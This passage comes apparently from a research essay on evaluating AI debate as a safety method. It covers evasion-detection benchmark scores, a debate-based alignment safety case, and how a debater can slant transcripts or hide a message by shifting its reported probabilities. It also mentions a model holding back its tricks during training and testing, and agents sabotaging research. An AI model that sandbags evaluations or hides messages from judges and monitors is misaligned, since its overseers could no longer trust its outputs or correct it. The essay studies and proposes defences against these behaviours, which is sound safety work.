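Cross-examination also fails if a debater avoids giving a definite answer. *SemEval-2026 Task 6* (Thomas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a competition to classify answers from US presidential interviews. *PolERo* (Ștefan and Nisioi, 2026) applies the same categories to 3,574 answers by Romanian presidents. When asked whether forests were a matter of national security, one president replied that they were a matter of "national spirit", which the annotators classed as deflection.

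The table gives macro-F1 scores for sorting answers into clear replies, ambivalent replies and non-replies, and for identifying nine types of answer. The competition used different English interviews from the later study, so the first two rows are not directly comparable.

| Program and language | Three classes | Nine types |
|---|---|---|
| Competition winner, English | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.4, English | 0.76 | 0.63 |
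| GPT-5.4, Romanian | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3.6-35B, Romanian | 0.76 | 0.68 |

Programs often confused ignoring a question with shifting its focus, and an implied answer with an overly general one. An older model, Llama 3.3, labeled 79.5% of the English answers as deflection when given a few examples. People also find these categories hard. The Romanian annotators' agreement on deflection was only 0.36, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

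A debater can decide whether to ask again without knowing the exact type of evasion. Identifying the type is still useful, because the competition winner got its three-class score by identifying the type first and then deriving the class from it.

The flags are also less useful when evasion is rare. In development tests, the program in *CSE-UOI at SemEval-2026 Task 6* caught 87% of ambivalent answers, and 87% of its flags were correct. About 60% of the answers in the English data are ambivalent, so the program must have wrongly flagged about 19% of the others. If only one answer in ten in a debate is ambivalent, it would flag about 26 answers in every 100, and only about 9 of those flags would be correct.

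That may be acceptable if the flags go only to the honest debater, who loses little by asking a copy an unnecessary question. Showing the flags to the judge would be riskier, because the judge might treat a flag as evidence of dishonesty. Thomas and colleagues likewise warn against using such predictions on their own as evidence about politicians.

Anyone using an ambiguity detector in debates should first test it on debates, because it may do worse on text that differs from its training data. Ștefan and Nisioi found that a model trained on Romanian answers mistook 54% of ambivalent English answers for clear ones.

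Even a perfect evasion detector could miss equivocation, because each of the estate agent's answers about the five minutes may look clear on its own. These programs assessed one question and answer at a time, but a detector for debates would have to compare a debater's answers with each other.

### What a good result would justify

If a debate passes the test, its users have reason to trust it on similar questions, with similar judges and debaters, when a few wrong verdicts would do little harm. Arguing that an AI system is safe takes much more. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* imagines an AI agent that works for about 12 hours in a data centre with no outside connection and then hands over a research paper. To argue that the agent will not sabotage the research, its developers would have to show that:

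1. Debate training has taught the agent to play the game about as well as possible.
2. Agents that play this well give correct answers in almost all cases.
3. The error rate stays low in use, because the developers keep training the agent.
4. The remaining errors are too few to cause unacceptable harm.

The test provides evidence for the second claim. The sketch proposes trial debates as a way to check human judgement, and says that one way a false argument could succeed is by defining a term differently in different subclaims. It says that cross-examination avoids this problem but prover-estimator debate does not, and suggests combining the two. Running the test with and without cross-examination would check whether cross-examination prevents the problem in practice.

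In these tests, the pattern of judges' errors matters more than their average score, because a debater can learn to exploit a mistake that judges make every time, while random mistakes should even out over training. A judge who is right 95% of the time overall might miss every ambiguity of one type, so the results should report accuracy separately for each type.

A good result would not support the other three claims. For example, a model might avoid using its most effective tricks during training so that training does not change them, and it could hold them back during the test too. The sketch offers only early ideas for ruling this out. The second claim also requires debate rules that defeat obfuscated arguments, and planting ambiguities does not test whether the rules do so. The researchers concluded in 2025 that nobody could yet make a strong safety argument of this kind.

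### Correct verdicts from slanted transcripts

A debater can report accurately, win a correct verdict and still use the debate to convey something the judge wasn't asked about. In an example from *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (September 2026), the judge must decide whether a bridge is unsafe. The debater proves that it is, but chooses evidence that suggests neglected maintenance caused the damage. The judge may then come away with a firm opinion about the cause as well.

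Holland, Zhu and Xue prove that Alice can hide a message in a doubly-efficient debate, where she reports a probability for each step. She can send a hidden "yes" by adding a small amount Δ to every probability, or a "no" by subtracting it. If Δ is small enough, Bob has no grounds to object at any step, and Alice wins almost as often as she otherwise would. But the small shifts add up, and the transcript reveals a substantial part of the message once the debate has around 1/Δ² steps.

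Under the published rules, the proof covers shifts of at most 1/2,400, even for the least sensitive arguments, so conveying the message would take millions of steps. The proof is therefore most relevant to extremely long computations. A debater writing ordinary prose, however, may be able to convey the message with a few well-chosen facts about maintenance.

The researchers propose a partial remedy, which lets Bob challenge Alice's average error over many recent steps. Checking 10,000 steps at a time would catch a steady shift of 1/15,000, but the judge has to do more work. With this check, an honest Alice with a true claim still wins at least 60% of the time, while an Alice who shifts her reports by a detectable amount wins less than 1% of the time. The check compares numbers, so it would not catch a debater who leaves out evidence that a flood damaged the bridge.

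The test with planted claims could include a check for this. In some debates, the experimenters would secretly ask the honest debater to suggest a particular cause while still winning the debate about whether the bridge is unsafe. They would then ask every judge what caused the damage. If judges in these debates name the suggested cause more often than judges in ordinary debates, the debater has influenced them on a question that neither side debated.
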